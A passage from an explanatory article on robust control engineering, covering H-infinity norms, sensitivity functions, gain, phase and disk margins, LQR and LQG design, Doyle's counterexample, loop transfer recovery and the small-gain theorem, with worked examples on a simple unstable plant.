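# H-infinity control and the structured singular value: certified robustness to model error, compared with robust reinforcement learning

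## Feedback, models and what a robustness guarantee says

Robust control is the part of control engineering that deals with machines whose behaviour the designer knows only approximately. Its central results are proofs that a particular controller keeps a machine stable as long as the real machine differs from its mathematical model by no more than a stated limit. Two of the main tools are H-infinity control, which designs controllers by limiting the worst-case amplification of signals, and the structured singular value (mu), which measures how much model error of a known pattern a design can tolerate. In *Feedback Control Theory*, Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990) trace the concern with model error to Hendrik Bode and his contemporaries, and say that the first mathematical description of uncertainty that engineers could calculate with appeared in the early 1980s. Reinforcement learning,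 in which a program learns by trial and error how to act, also has a robust branch, but its guarantees are of a different kind.

### The plant and the loop

Control engineers call the physical system they want to control the plant, such as an aircraft, a chemical reactor or the 36-segment mirror of the Keck telescope in Hawaii. The controller is the rule, today usually a program, that turns measurements of the plant into inputs to it. Plant and controller form a closed loop when each drives the other, and the loop is open if either connection is cut. Åström and Murray (2008) warn in *Feedback Systems* that ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning about a closed loop becomes circular, so the engineer has to analyse the loop as a whole. Feedback can make a system insensitive to outside influences and to variations in its own parts, but it can also cause oscillation or runaway behaviour in a plant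 that was stable without feedback.

A very small plant is enough to show most of this. Let its state be a single number x, which should stay at zero, and let u be the input:

dx/dt = x + u

With u = 0 and time in seconds, x grows like e^t, so the plant is unstable. An offset of 0.01 passes 1 in under five seconds. The controller u = -2x changes the equation to dx/dt = x - 2x = -x, whose solutions decay like e^(-t), and the same offset shrinks to less than a hundredth of its size in five seconds. The closed loop is stable, meaning that it returns to rest by itself and that inputs of limited size produce responses of limited size.

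Some unstable plants are harder to control than this one. In a 1989 lecture, published as Stein (2003), Gunter Stein used the example of a stick balanced on the hand. If all the mass is at the tip, the stick falls away from vertical at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the length. The rate is about 3 per second for a one-metre stick and about 10 per second for a ten-centimetre one. Stein could balance a long stick but not a very short one. He estimated the useful bandwidth of a human controller at roughly 2 hertz. If so, balancing gets much harder once the stick is shorter than about a foot and a half.

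### Transfer functions and the H-infinity norm

Differential equations are awkward to chain together, so engineers take their Laplace transform, which turns differentiation into multiplication by a variable s. The plant's equation becomes sX = X + U, so X = U/(s-1). The transfer function is the ratio of output to input, here P(s) = 1/(s-1). Its poles are the values of s at which it becomes infinite, and a pole at p contributes a term e^(pt) to the response. A system is stable when every pole has a negative real part. This plant's only pole is at +1, which is why its response grows like e^t.

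Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of -1 and ω is a frequency in radians per second, gives the frequency response G(jω) of a stable linear system G. If the input is a sine wave of frequency ω, then after the initial transient dies away the output is a sine wave of the same frequency. Its amplitude is |G(jω)| times that of the input, and its phase is shifted by the angle of the complex number G(jω).

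The H-infinity norm of G, written ‖G‖∞, is the largest value of |G(jω)| over all frequencies. More importantly for robustness, it is also the largest factor by which G can multiply the size of any input, not just a sine wave. Here a signal's size is the square root of its energy, and its energy is the integral of its square over time. Doyle and colleagues prove this with Parseval's theorem, which implies that the output energy equals, up to a constant, the integral over frequency of |G(jω)|² times the input's energy density. Replacing |G(jω)| by its peak cannot decrease that integral, so the norm is an upper limit. An input with its energy concentrated in a narrow band around the peak frequency can come arbitrarily close to the limit, so no smaller number would work.

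Evaluating |G(jω)| on a grid of frequencies can miss the peak of a lightly damped system. For example, the response of 1/(s² + 10⁻⁶s + 1) reaches one million at ω = 1, in a band about a millionth wide, but is only about 5 at ω = 0.9. It is safer to find the norm by bisection, computing the eigenvalues of a single matrix at each step to test whether the norm is below a chosen number.

### Sensitivity and complementary sensitivity

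Write C for the controller's transfer function and L = PC for the loop, the product met in going once round. Let r be the value the plant's output should follow. Two functions of L describe most of what the closed loop does:

S = 1/(1 + L)  and  T = L/(1 + L)

The sensitivity S gives the tracking error that r produces. The complementary sensitivity T gives the output that r produces and, apart from a sign, the output that sensor noise produces. Since S + T = 1 at every frequency, no controller can make both small at the same frequency. A designer usually wants S small at low frequencies, where commands and disturbances lie, and T small at high frequencies, where the noise lies.

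For the small plant with C = 2, the loop is L = 2/(s-1), and

S = (s-1)/(s+1)  and  T = 2/(s+1)

Since jω - 1 and jω + 1 have the same magnitude, |S(jω)| is 1 at every frequency and ‖S‖∞ = 1. The magnitude of T is 2/√(1 + ω²), which is largest at zero frequency, so ‖T‖∞ = 2. The loop is stable but tracks a constant reference poorly. Because T(0) = 2, the output settles at 2 when the reference is 1. Raising the controller gain from 2 to 11 would bring the output to 1.1.

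S is called the sensitivity because it is also the ratio of a small relative change in T to the small relative change in the plant that caused it. With S(0) = -1, a plant whose gain is 1% too high gives a steady output about 1% too low, so feedback here stabilizes the plant without making the steady output more accurate.

T can be stable even when the closed loop is not. Suppose the controller were (s-1)/(s+1), chosen to cancel the plant's unstable pole. Then L = 1/(s+1) and T = 1/(s+2), which is stable. But the transfer function from a force on the plant to its output still has the pole at +1, so even a tiny push makes the output grow like e^t. Doyle and colleagues therefore require internal stability, which means that the transfer function from every outside signal to every signal inside the loop must be stable.

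### Why every model is wrong

All the calculations so far concern the nominal model, the equations the designer works with, but the controller will have to run on the real machine. To get a transfer function from that machine, the engineer replaces it with idealised parts, writes physical laws for them, then linearises and simplifies the result. Each step loses some detail. The telescope model, for instance, treats the mirror segments as perfectly rigid, whereas real structures have flexible modes, in which they bend and vibrate at their own frequencies. Real actuators take time to respond. Parameters also change, as a car's mass does with its passengers and luggage.

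Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, quote a military specification for flight controls that lists further causes: errors in the data, manufacturing tolerances, ageing, wear, off-nominal power supplies, and maintenance mistakes. They add that a model is normally good only for a certain range of inputs, and that modelers rarely state this range because no rule in systems theory requires them to.

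Models also tend to fail above some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. Beyond it, the designer can no longer predict the plant's response and can count only on it shrinking as frequency rises. Stein stresses that the hardware sets this limit and that no choice of controller can change it.

### Disturbances and model error

Doyle and colleagues put the two kinds of ignorance side by side in one equation:

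y = (P + Δ)u + n

Here y is the output, n is an unknown disturbance, and Δ (Delta) is the unknown difference between the plant and the nominal model P. The disturbance adds to the output from outside the loop. The model error multiplies u, which depends on y in a closed loop, so the effect of Δ on y feeds back through Δ.

In the small plant, model error can cause instability that a bounded disturbance cannot. With a disturbance d and the controller u = -2x, the state obeys dx/dt = -x + d. If d never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude, x converges to the interval from -0.1 to 0.1. A disturbance ten times larger produces a deviation at most ten times larger, and no bounded disturbance can make this linear loop unstable. But if there is no disturbance and the actuator delivers only 40% of what the controller commands, then dx/dt = x - 0.8x = 0.2x, and the state doubles about every three and a half seconds.

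Delay can also destabilise the loop. Suppose the actuator delivers its full force but approaches the commanded value gradually, with a time constant of τ seconds. The closed-loop poles are the roots of τs² + (1-τ)s + 1, which have negative real parts only when τ is below 1. At τ = 1 the loop oscillates at constant amplitude, and above 1 the oscillations grow.

Disturbance and model error are cleanly separate only in linear models. If the actuator cannot push harder than 1, then once x exceeds 1 it grows whatever the controller commands, and a large enough gust can push x past 1. Stein makes the general point that a closed loop with an unstable part is stable only locally. The linear model leaves out the actuator's limit, which is part of the plant.

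Comparing the model with the plant before closing the loop can be misleading. Åström and Murray take the plants 100/(s+1) and 100/((s+1)(0.025s+1)²), which differ by two fast lags of 25 milliseconds each. Their responses to a sudden constant input are barely distinguishable on a plot, but under the simple controller u = r - y the first loop is stable and the second is unstable. The plants 100/(s+1) and 100/(s-1) respond very differently without feedback, because the first is stable and the second is unstable, yet the same controller turns them into 100/(s+101) and 100/(s+99), which are nearly the same system. How much a given model error matters therefore depends on the loop around it.

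### The form of a guarantee

A robustness guarantee is a proven statement that, with a given controller, a property holds for every plant in a given set. For the small plant, let the set contain every k/(s-1) with k greater than 1/2, where k is the unknown strength of the actuator. The property is that the loop with u = -2x is stable. The proof covers all of these infinitely many plants, including those never simulated, because the state obeys dx/dt = (1-2k)x, which decays exactly when k exceeds 1/2.

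Simulation gives weaker assurance than a robustness guarantee. Åström and Murray simulate a car's cruise controller on a 3-degree hill, with masses from 1,600 to 2,000 kilograms, three gear ratios and speeds from 10 to 40 metres per second, and find it satisfactory throughout. This is good evidence that the controller tolerates variations in those parameters, but it doesn't show how engine dynamics missing from the model would affect it.

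For sets that include missing dynamics, the proof usually bounds a norm and applies the small-gain theorem. When the error is expressed as a fraction of the plant's response, the relevant norm is the peak of T. Åström and Murray calculate that a loop whose T peaks at 2 stays stable under any gain change of less than 50%. The small loop fails at exactly this limit, when its actuator loses 50% of its gain. The older gain and phase margins give the permitted change in gain alone or in phase alone.

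The property can also be stronger than stability. For example, if k is at least 3/4, the state decays at least as fast as e^(-t/2). Robust stability is a guarantee of stability over the whole set, and robust performance is a guarantee of some stated quality of behaviour over the whole set.

Choosing the set of plants takes most of the judgement. In one method from Doyle and colleagues, the designer measures the plant's frequency response many times, fits a nominal model, and makes the set wide enough to contain every measurement. The resulting set is often awkward to describe mathematically, so the designer encloses it in a larger, simpler one. The guarantee still holds, but the controller now has to handle plants that cannot occur, and it may perform worse on the real plant than another controller would. Engineers call such a design conservative.

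The guarantee gives no information about a plant outside the set. The plant with the slow actuator is outside the set k/(s-1), because no choice of k reproduces a lag. The loop is stable at τ = 0.5 and unstable at τ = 1.2, but the one-line proof covers neither case. Measurement can make it more or less plausible that the real machine belongs to the set, but mathematics cannot settle whether it does. Doyle and colleagues call the step from model to machine a "leap of faith" and expect good technique only to make it more manageable.

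Reinforcement learning deals with much the same situation, but it calls the controller a policy and usually guarantees a different property. After each time step the policy receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The return is the sum of all rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward is -x², taken once a second, with γ = 0.9 and the state starting at 1. The policy u = -2x then earns a return of about -1.14. A guarantee in this setting is typically a lower limit on the expected return for every plant in a set. Robust Markov decision processes are designed for computing this limit.

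## Gain and phase margins, and the optimal controllers that lacked them (1932 to 1978)

Margins are the oldest robustness guarantee in control engineering. A margin is how far one property of a loop, such as its gain, can change before the closed loop becomes unstable. Engineers at Bell Labs developed margins in the 1930s for telephone amplifiers. From about 1960, control theorists turned to designing controllers that minimize a cost function, and in 1978 John Doyle, then a consultant at Honeywell, showed that such a controller can have almost no margin.

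### Nyquist's stability test

A feedback amplifier sends part of its output back to its input. If too much returns in step with the input, the amplifier "sings", meaning that it oscillates with no input. Harry Nyquist's *Regeneration Theory* (1932) gave a stability test that needs only the frequency response of the open loop, which an engineer can measure with sine waves before closing the loop. *Regeneration Theory and Experiment* (1934), also from Bell Labs, checked the test experimentally.

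The test uses a plot of the complex number L(jω) as ω goes from -∞ to +∞. The plot is a closed curve because L fades to zero at high frequencies. The critical point is -1. If L(jω) = -1 at some frequency, a sine wave of that frequency returns from one trip around the loop with the same size and the opposite sign. The controller subtracts the measurement, which flips the sign back, so the wave sustains itself. The closed loop is stable exactly when the curve circles -1 counterclockwise as many times as L has unstable poles.

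This follows from counting angles. The function 1 + L is a fraction whose numerator is zero at the closed-loop poles and whose denominator is zero at the poles of L. As ω runs from -∞ to +∞, each factor jω - a makes half a turn, counterclockwise if a has a negative real part and clockwise if it has a positive one. If every pole is stable, the half-turns in the numerator and denominator cancel. Each unstable pole of L adds one full counterclockwise turn, and each unstable closed-loop pole adds one full clockwise turn. A stable closed loop has no unstable poles, so only the counterclockwise turns from L can remain.

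For the small plant with u = -2x, L = 2/(s-1) and 1 + L(jω) = (jω+1)/(jω-1), which has magnitude 1 at every frequency. The curve of L(jω) is therefore a circle of radius 1 centred on the critical point. It starts and ends at 0, reaches -2 at zero frequency, and encircles the critical point once counterclockwise. This matches the one unstable pole of L, so the closed loop is stable.

### Gain, phase and delay margins

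Multiplying the loop by a constant g scales the circle, which then passes through 0 and -2g. It surrounds -1 only if g is above 0.5. The gain margin is therefore 0.5 to infinity, which agrees with the earlier calculation for an actuator of unknown strength.

The phase margin is measured at the frequency where |L(jω)| = 1. Setting 2/√(1+ω²) = 1 gives ω = √3, or 1.73 radians per second, where L is -0.5 - 0.87j. That point lies on the unit circle 60 degrees away from -1, so the phase margin is 60 degrees, the extra lag at this frequency that would bring the loop to the edge of instability. A pure delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ωτ radians without changing amplitudes. Sixty degrees is 1.05 radians, so the delay margin is 1.05/1.73, about 0.6 seconds.

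A loop can have a large phase margin and a tiny delay margin. Raising the controller gain from 2 to 100 on the same plant increases the phase margin to 89 degrees, but |L| then equals 1 near 100 radians per second, so a delay of 16 milliseconds destabilises the loop.

Hendrik Bode's *Relations Between Attenuation and Phase in Feedback Amplifier Design* (1940) covers how to shape gain and phase so that the amplifier does not oscillate. If a stable loop has no delay and no zeros (values of s at which the transfer function is zero) with positive real part, its gain curve determines its phase curve. Gain that falls in proportion to 1/ω brings a phase lag of about 90 degrees, and gain that falls in proportion to 1/ω² brings a lag of about 180. A designer who makes the gain drop quickly, to limit the effect of noise and unmodelled dynamics, therefore reduces the phase margin.

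A typical requirement is a gain margin of a factor of two (about 6 decibels) in either direction and a phase margin of 45 degrees. The rules for aircraft contain similar figures.

### Changes in gain and phase together

Each margin measures tolerance to a change in gain or phase alone, but a real actuator or sensor changes both. For example, when the slow actuator from the previous section has a time constant of 1 second, the small loop oscillates at 1 radian per second. At that frequency the actuator multiplies the signal by 1/(1+j), which reduces its amplitude to 0.71 of its original value and delays it by 45 degrees. The loop can tolerate losing half its gain or adding 60 degrees of lag separately, but these two smaller changes together put L exactly on -1.

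Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, construct a seventh-order loop that has a phase margin of 45 degrees and stays stable when its gain is multiplied by anything from 0.2 to 2.1. These margins would satisfy most requirements, but the loop's Nyquist curve passes about 0.12 from the critical point, near 2.3 radians per second. Raising the gain by 10% and adding 5 degrees of lag at that frequency is enough to make the loop unstable. Hand-designed controllers rarely had this problem because they had few adjustable parameters. Seiler and colleagues warn that an optimiser searching a rich class of controllers can improve both margins while reducing the loop's tolerance to simultaneous changes in gain and phase.

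The disk margin covers combined changes. Multiply the loop by a complex number f of the form

f = (2 + δ)/(2 - δ), with |δ| < α

where δ is complex. The values of f fill a disk around 1, whose size depends on α. The loop reaches the edge of instability when 1 + fL = 0, and substituting for f turns this into δ(S - T)/2 = 1. The smallest δ that can satisfy this equation at any frequency has magnitude

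α_max = 1/‖(S - T)/2‖∞

which is the symmetric disk margin. Stability holds for every f inside the disk of that size, and some f on its boundary destroys it.

For the small loop, (S - T)/2 = (s-3)/(2(s+1)), which has a peak magnitude of 1.5 at zero frequency, so α_max = 2/3. The disk meets the real axis at (2 - 2/3)/(2 + 2/3) = 0.5 and at the reciprocal, 2. It meets the unit circle at an angle whose cosine is 0.8, or 36.9 degrees. The loop therefore stays stable if the gain alone changes by any factor between 0.5 and 2, or if the phase alone changes by less than 36.9 degrees. It also stays stable under any combined change in gain and phase that lies inside the disk.

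These limits are tighter than the separate margins partly because the disk is symmetric, so it allows the gain to rise and fall by equal factors. With f = 1/(1 - δ) instead, the margin is 1/‖S‖∞, the distance from the Nyquist curve to -1. That distance is 1 here, so the permitted f are all the complex numbers with real part above 1/2. They include every gain above 0.5 and every phase change below 60 degrees, which are exactly the two separate margins. With f = 1 + δ, the margin is 1/‖T‖∞ = 0.5, which gives the 50% limit mentioned earlier.

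A single disk for all frequencies is still crude, because model error varies with frequency. Seiler and colleagues show measurements from many hard disk drives that match the design model up to a certain frequency and then scatter in both gain and phase. They recommend computing the disk margin at each frequency and comparing it with the model error expected there. For the small loop, the symmetric margin rises from 0.67 at zero frequency towards 2 at high frequencies. The comparison then proves stability for actuator time constants up to 0.71 seconds, while the true limit is 1 second.

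### Linear-quadratic control

Classical designers shaped one loop at a time by hand. *Optimal Linear Control* (Harvey, Safonov and colleagues, 1979), the final report of a Honeywell programme for the US Navy, lists what the new theory of about 1960 promised instead: optimal performance, guaranteed stability, designs that use all the inputs together, and synthesis by computer. With few exceptions, according to the report, engineers had not seen these benefits.

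The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) starts from a plant with several states, written dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and a cost that is the integral over time of

xᵀQx + uᵀRu

The designer chooses the matrices Q and R, which set the price of deviations and of control effort. The controller with the lowest cost is u = -Kx with K = R⁻¹BᵀP, where the matrix P solves the Riccati equation

AᵀP + PA + Q - PBR⁻¹BᵀP = 0

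For the small plant with cost qx² + u², the Riccati equation is 2P + q - P² = 0, and the optimal gain is K = 1 + √(1+q). As q goes to zero, leaving only the penalty on control effort, the optimal controller approaches u = -2x. The gain K = 1.5 also stabilises the plant, but no choice of q makes it optimal.

The LQR has good margins although neither Q nor R mentions them. With a single input and R = 1, adding and subtracting jωP in the Riccati equation and multiplying by the plant's response gives

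|1 + L(jω)|² = 1 + Bᵀ(-jωI - Aᵀ)⁻¹ Q (jωI - A)⁻¹ B

where L = K(sI - A)⁻¹B is the loop seen at the plant's input. The last term is never negative, so |1 + L(jω)| is at least 1 at every frequency. Molander and Willems (1980), in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, credit Rudolf Kalman with this inequality. For the small plant the right side is 1 + q/(1+ω²).

The Nyquist curve of an LQR loop L therefore never enters the circle of radius 1 around -1. Multiplying L by a gain g puts the curve through -1 only if L = -1/g at some frequency. For g above 1/2, that point lies between -2 and 0, inside the circle, so the loop stays stable for every such gain. A point on the unit circle that is exactly 1 away from -1 forms an equilateral triangle with -1 and the origin, so the phase margin is at least 60 degrees. The loop 2/(s-1) traces the boundary of the circle around -1, so neither bound can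 be improved.

Plants with several inputs need a stronger result, because the gains of different actuators can change at once. Safonov and Fan (1997), in their history of the subject, *Editorial*, credit P. K. Wong's 1975 MIT master's thesis with the proof that the gain range holds in all input channels simultaneously. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, extended the result to phase changes, unmodelled linear dynamics and some time-varying nonlinearities.

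Tsitsiklis and Athans (1983), in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators*, proved the same margins for nonlinear plants in which the control enters linearly, provided the control penalty is quadratic. A steeper penalty weakens the guarantee. With u⁴ in place of u², their condition covers a gain loss of up to 25%, compared with 50% for the quadratic penalty.

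Engineers still use the theorem. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) designs controllers to suppress wing rock, a self-sustained rolling oscillation of aircraft. On the plant it analyses, an LQR controller and a competing nonlinear design have about equally large margins, but the inequality guarantees the LQR's input margins at every flight condition, without a separate check at each one.

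The guarantee has three important limits:

- It requires exact measurement of every state.
- The gain of an LQR loop falls only like 1/ω at high frequencies, which Harvey and colleagues say is often too slow. A compensator that steepens the fall reduces the margins.
- It applies to continuous time. A computer that updates the input at fixed intervals solves a discrete-time version of the problem, and no uniform margin exists there. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, give a two-state plant with control weight ε for which a gain increase of 2√ε destabilises the optimal loop, however small ε becomes.

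### Adding a state estimator

Sensors usually measure only some of the states, and with noise. The standard remedy is a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by running a copy of the nominal model alongside the plant. The filter gives the copy the same commands u and continually corrects its state by a gain k times the difference between the measured output and the copy's output. If the noises are Gaussian, the controller with the lowest expected cost applies the LQR gain to this estimate as if it were the true state. This is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, and engineers can design its two gains separately.

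The filter makes the small plant less robust. Let the filter gain and the controller gain both be 2, and let the actuator deliver m times the command. The closed-loop poles are the roots of s² + 2s + 4m - 3, so the loop is stable only for m above 0.75, compared with 0.5 without the filter. The filter therefore halves the permitted loss of gain, from 50% to 25%, even though the optimisation is still correct.

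LQG controllers caused trouble in applications before there was a theory to explain it. Safonov and Fan recount a classified design study in which an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft also gave disappointing results. Howard Rosenbrock and P. D. McMorran had complained in 1971 that LQG theory left out an essential requirement, an adequate margin when loop gains change in any combination. Safonov and Fan say that by 1975 most doctoral students in control no longer studied the classical methods.

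### Doyle's counterexample

Engineers could still hope that LQG controllers had some guaranteed margin, if a smaller one than the LQR. The complete abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, is "There are none." The proof is an example with two states, one input and one measurement:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

The disturbance w is white noise of intensity σ and enters both states equally. The sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost is the long-run average of q(x₁+x₂)² + u². Both Riccati equations have simple solutions. The controller is u = -f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where the hats mark estimates, and the filter corrects both estimates with the same gain d, where

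f = 2 + √(4+q)  and  d = 2 + √(4+σ)

Now let the actuator deliver mu when the controller commands u, while the filter's copy of the model keeps the nominal value m = 1. The four closed-loop poles are the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial whose last two coefficients are

d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)df  and  1 - (m-1)df

All the roots can have negative real parts only if every coefficient is positive, and the constant term becomes negative when m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). For q = σ = 1, f and d are both 4.24, and a 5.6% increase in the actuator's gain destabilises the loop. For q = σ = 1000, both are 33.7, and a 0.09% increase is enough. Since f and d are always above 4, a 6.25% increase destabilises the loop for every q and σ.

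The coefficient of s limits gain losses in a similar way. The full stability conditions give these ranges:

| q = σ | Stable gains with both states measured | Stable gains with the Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 to ∞ | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| 100 | 0.16 to ∞ | 0.938 to 1.0067 |
| 1000 | 0.059 to ∞ | 0.973 to 1.0009 |

The feedback gain f is the same in both columns, so the filter causes the whole difference. As q grows, the LQR range widens while the upper limit of the LQG range approaches 1. Doyle pointed out that practitioners had been informally lowering the control weight and raising the assumed disturbance to make loops less sensitive, and that in this example both changes make the margins worse. He concluded that LQG designers, like classical ones, have to test the margins of each design.

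The plant in the example is unstable, but Doyle stated that stable plants without troublesome zeros can show the same behaviour, and Lee and colleagues give a stable discrete-time example. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) reports that pure LQG controllers for the LIGO detectors have unacceptable stability margins, while the existing hand-tuned controller meets the requirements. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that learning by trial and error does not avoid the problem on a sampled version of Doyle's plant.

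### Why the optimum is fragile

The fragility starts with the cost, which penalises the state only through the sum x₁ + x₂. The plant can rest at x₁ = c, x₂ = -c with a constant input u = c, where the sum is zero and the only cost is the control effort. When q is large, that effort has little relative weight, and the optimal controller corrects drift along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 very slowly. Harvey and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which some closed-loop poles move to the zeros of the response from the input to the penalised quantity as the control weight shrinks, and the others move off to infinity. Here that response is s/(s-1)², which has a zero at s = 0, on the stability boundary.

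The filter has the same weakness. The response from the disturbance w to the measurement is also s/(s-1)², so slow disturbances barely show in y and the filter corrects slowly for them. With m = 1, the four closed-loop poles are the roots of

s² + √(4+q) s + 1  and  s² + √(4+σ) s + 1

The two roots of each factor multiply to 1, so making one faster makes the other slower. At q = σ = 1000 the poles are at -31.7 and -0.032, each occurring twice. A very small change in the polynomial can make a pole at -0.032 unstable.

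The gain error supplies that change. If m = 1, the command u drives the plant and the filter's copy equally and cancels out of the estimation error, which then decays on its own. If m differs from 1, the mismatch (m-1)u drives the error. The command depends on the estimate, so this creates an extra feedback path with strength proportional to df. At zero frequency, L = -df/(1+df), so a large df puts the Nyquist curve almost on the critical point, -1. L is -0.947 for q = σ = 1 and -0.9991 for q = σ = 1000. The sensitivity S there equals 1 + df, or about 19 and 1,136.

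Minimising the expected cost does not prevent this, because that cost averages over disturbances and sensor noise but does not account for model error. Lee and colleagues measure the effect in a related discrete-time example, in which the control weight and the sensor noise both equal ε. As ε shrinks, the optimal cost approaches a constant, but the extra cost from a given small error in the model's input gain grows like ε^(-3/2). The optimal design therefore becomes more fragile as the sensor improves. They concede that the example is contrived, but add that similar sensitivity appears in plants with high gain in some directions and low gain in others.

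### Loop transfer recovery

Doyle ended his paper by suggesting a repair, which is to design the filter for noise that does not exist. Harvey and colleagues describe the method the Honeywell group developed from it, later called loop transfer recovery. In place of the true disturbance intensity Q₀, the designer gives the filter equations

Q₀ + ρBVBᵀ

where V is any positive definite matrix and ρ is a number to increase step by step. The added term represents noise entering at the plant's input. A wrong actuator gain acts like an unknown force at the same place, so a filter built for large forces there relies less on the model's prediction and more on the measurement. As ρ goes to infinity, the margins approach those of the LQR.

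The price is accuracy, because a filter that follows the measurement closely also passes on its noise. Doyle's example with q = σ = 1 shows how steep the price can be. The last column below gives the average cost under the noise that is really present, as a multiple of the LQG optimum:

| Added input noise ρ | Stable gains | Cost relative to optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 2.5 |
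| 10,000 | 0.60 to 2.45 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 to 6.05 | about 600 |

A design that tolerates the customary doubling of the gain has a cost more than ten times the optimum. Even the design in the third row tolerates a gain reduction of only 40%. The trade-off is less severe for other plants, since Doyle chose this one to make the point, but larger margins raise the cost for all of them.

Mahinzaeim and Mehran (2025), in *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications*, describe two further limits. Full recovery is possible only if the plant has no zeros with zero or positive real part, and a loop that recovered the infinite gain margin would be impractical because no real system can maintain the high-frequency gain it needs in the presence of noise. Engineers therefore stop at partial recovery, which reduces the controller's high-frequency activity but worsens low-frequency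 performance. The designer must also find the right compromise largely by trial, since the weights and noise intensities have no obvious relation to the loop's gain and phase.

Loop transfer recovery was nevertheless one of the most common robust design methods in the 1980s. Mahinzaeim and Mehran attribute its decline as a research topic partly to the move towards methods that express the robustness requirement as a limit on a norm and optimise that norm directly.

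## The small-gain theorem and bounded model error (1966 to 1981)

The norm-based methods that displaced loop transfer recovery rest on the small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966. It lets engineers prove stability from a limit on the size of the model error. I. W. Sandberg of Bell Labs had published closely related conditions in 1964. Safonov and Fan recall that in 1975 control theorists still regarded the theorem as an "exotic plaything" for specialists in nonlinear systems.

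### The theorem and its proof

The gain of a system is the smallest number γ such that, from time 0 to any later time T, the output's size is at most γ times the input's size. For a stable linear system, this is the H-infinity norm. The definition also applies to systems without a transfer function. For example, an amplifier whose factor drifts between -0.4 and 0.3 has gain 0.4, and an actuator that reproduces small commands but limits its output to magnitude 1 has gain 1.

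Connect two systems G₁ and G₂ in a loop, with outside signals d₁ and d₂ added at their inputs:

e₁ = d₁ + G₂e₂  and  e₂ = d₂ + G₁e₁

Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, proved that the loop is stable if the product of the two gains is below one. The proof takes the size of both sides of each equation over the interval from 0 to T and inserts the second inequality into the first:

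‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + γ₂‖e₂‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + γ₂‖d₂‖ + γ₁γ₂‖e₁‖

Moving the last term to the left gives

‖e₁‖ ≤ (‖d₁‖ + γ₂‖d₂‖)/(1 - γ₁γ₂)

and the same steps bound e₂. Subtracting γ₁γ₂‖e₁‖ from both sides is legitimate only if ‖e₁‖ is finite, which is why the argument starts with a finite interval. The final bound does not depend on T except through the sizes of d₁ and d₂, so it holds for all time.

The proof does not require the systems to be linear or to stay the same over time, but it does assume that the loop equations have a solution. *Input–Output Stability* (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011) gives a case where they usually have none. If both systems copy their input to their output, the equations can hold only when d₁ + d₂ = 0.

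Zames ended his paper by suggesting that coarse information about a system, without knowledge of its internal structure, may be enough to predict its qualitative behaviour. *The Legacy of George Zames* (1998), a memorial article by his friends, treats this idea as the theme of his career.

The theorem is nearly useless when applied directly to a plant and its controller, because feedback reduces errors through high loop gain and the theorem requires low loop gain. An unstable plant such as 1/(s-1) has no finite gain. The theorem became useful for control design when engineers applied it to a different pair of systems.

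### Isolating the unknown part

Suppose the true plant is P(1 + Δ), where P is the nominal model and Δ is an unknown stable system. This is multiplicative error, in which Δ is the error as a fraction of the plant's response. Draw Δ as a separate block that receives the command u and adds its output η to the command. With no outside signals, the controller produces u = -CP(u + η), and solving for u gives

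u = -Tη

The closed loop therefore consists of the unknown block Δ connected to one known system M, which here is -T. M is stable because the nominal loop is stable, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability whenever the gain of Δ is below 1/‖T‖∞.

The same rearrangement works wherever the error sits. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, write every transfer function of the true loop as

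H + JΔ(1 - MΔ)⁻¹N

where H, J, M and N belong to the nominal loop and are stable. Instability can enter only through the factor (1 - MΔ)⁻¹. Safonov's 1977 doctoral thesis had already made a standard problem of pulling the uncertain gains out of a system in this way.

For the small plant 1/(s-1) with u = -2x, ‖T‖∞ is 2, so the limit is 1/2, the same as the earlier limit for changes in gain. It now also covers dynamic errors and errors that vary with time. If the actuator delivers 1 + δ(t) times the command, the state obeys dx/dt = -(1 + 2δ(t))x, so it decays however fast δ changes, as long as |δ(t)| stays below some number smaller than 1/2. An actuator that cannot push harder than 1 violates the condition once |u| reaches 2, or |x| reaches 1, because its shortfall, |u| - 1, is then half the command. The opening section showed that no controller can recover from an offset beyond |x| = 1.

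### Other places for the error

Each way of attaching Δ to the plant gives a different M. In the table, W is a known factor that scales the error, and the last column gives the permitted size of Δ for the small loop when W = 1.

| True plant | Condition for stability when ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ 1 | Limit on ‖Δ‖∞ for the small loop |
|---|---|---|
| P(1 + WΔ), multiplicative | ‖WT‖∞ < 1 | 1/2 |
| P + WΔ, additive | ‖WCS‖∞ < 1 | 1/2 |
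| P/(1 + WΔP), feedback around the plant | ‖WPS‖∞ < 1 | 1 |
| P/(1 + WΔ), inverse multiplicative | ‖WS‖∞ < 1 | 1 |

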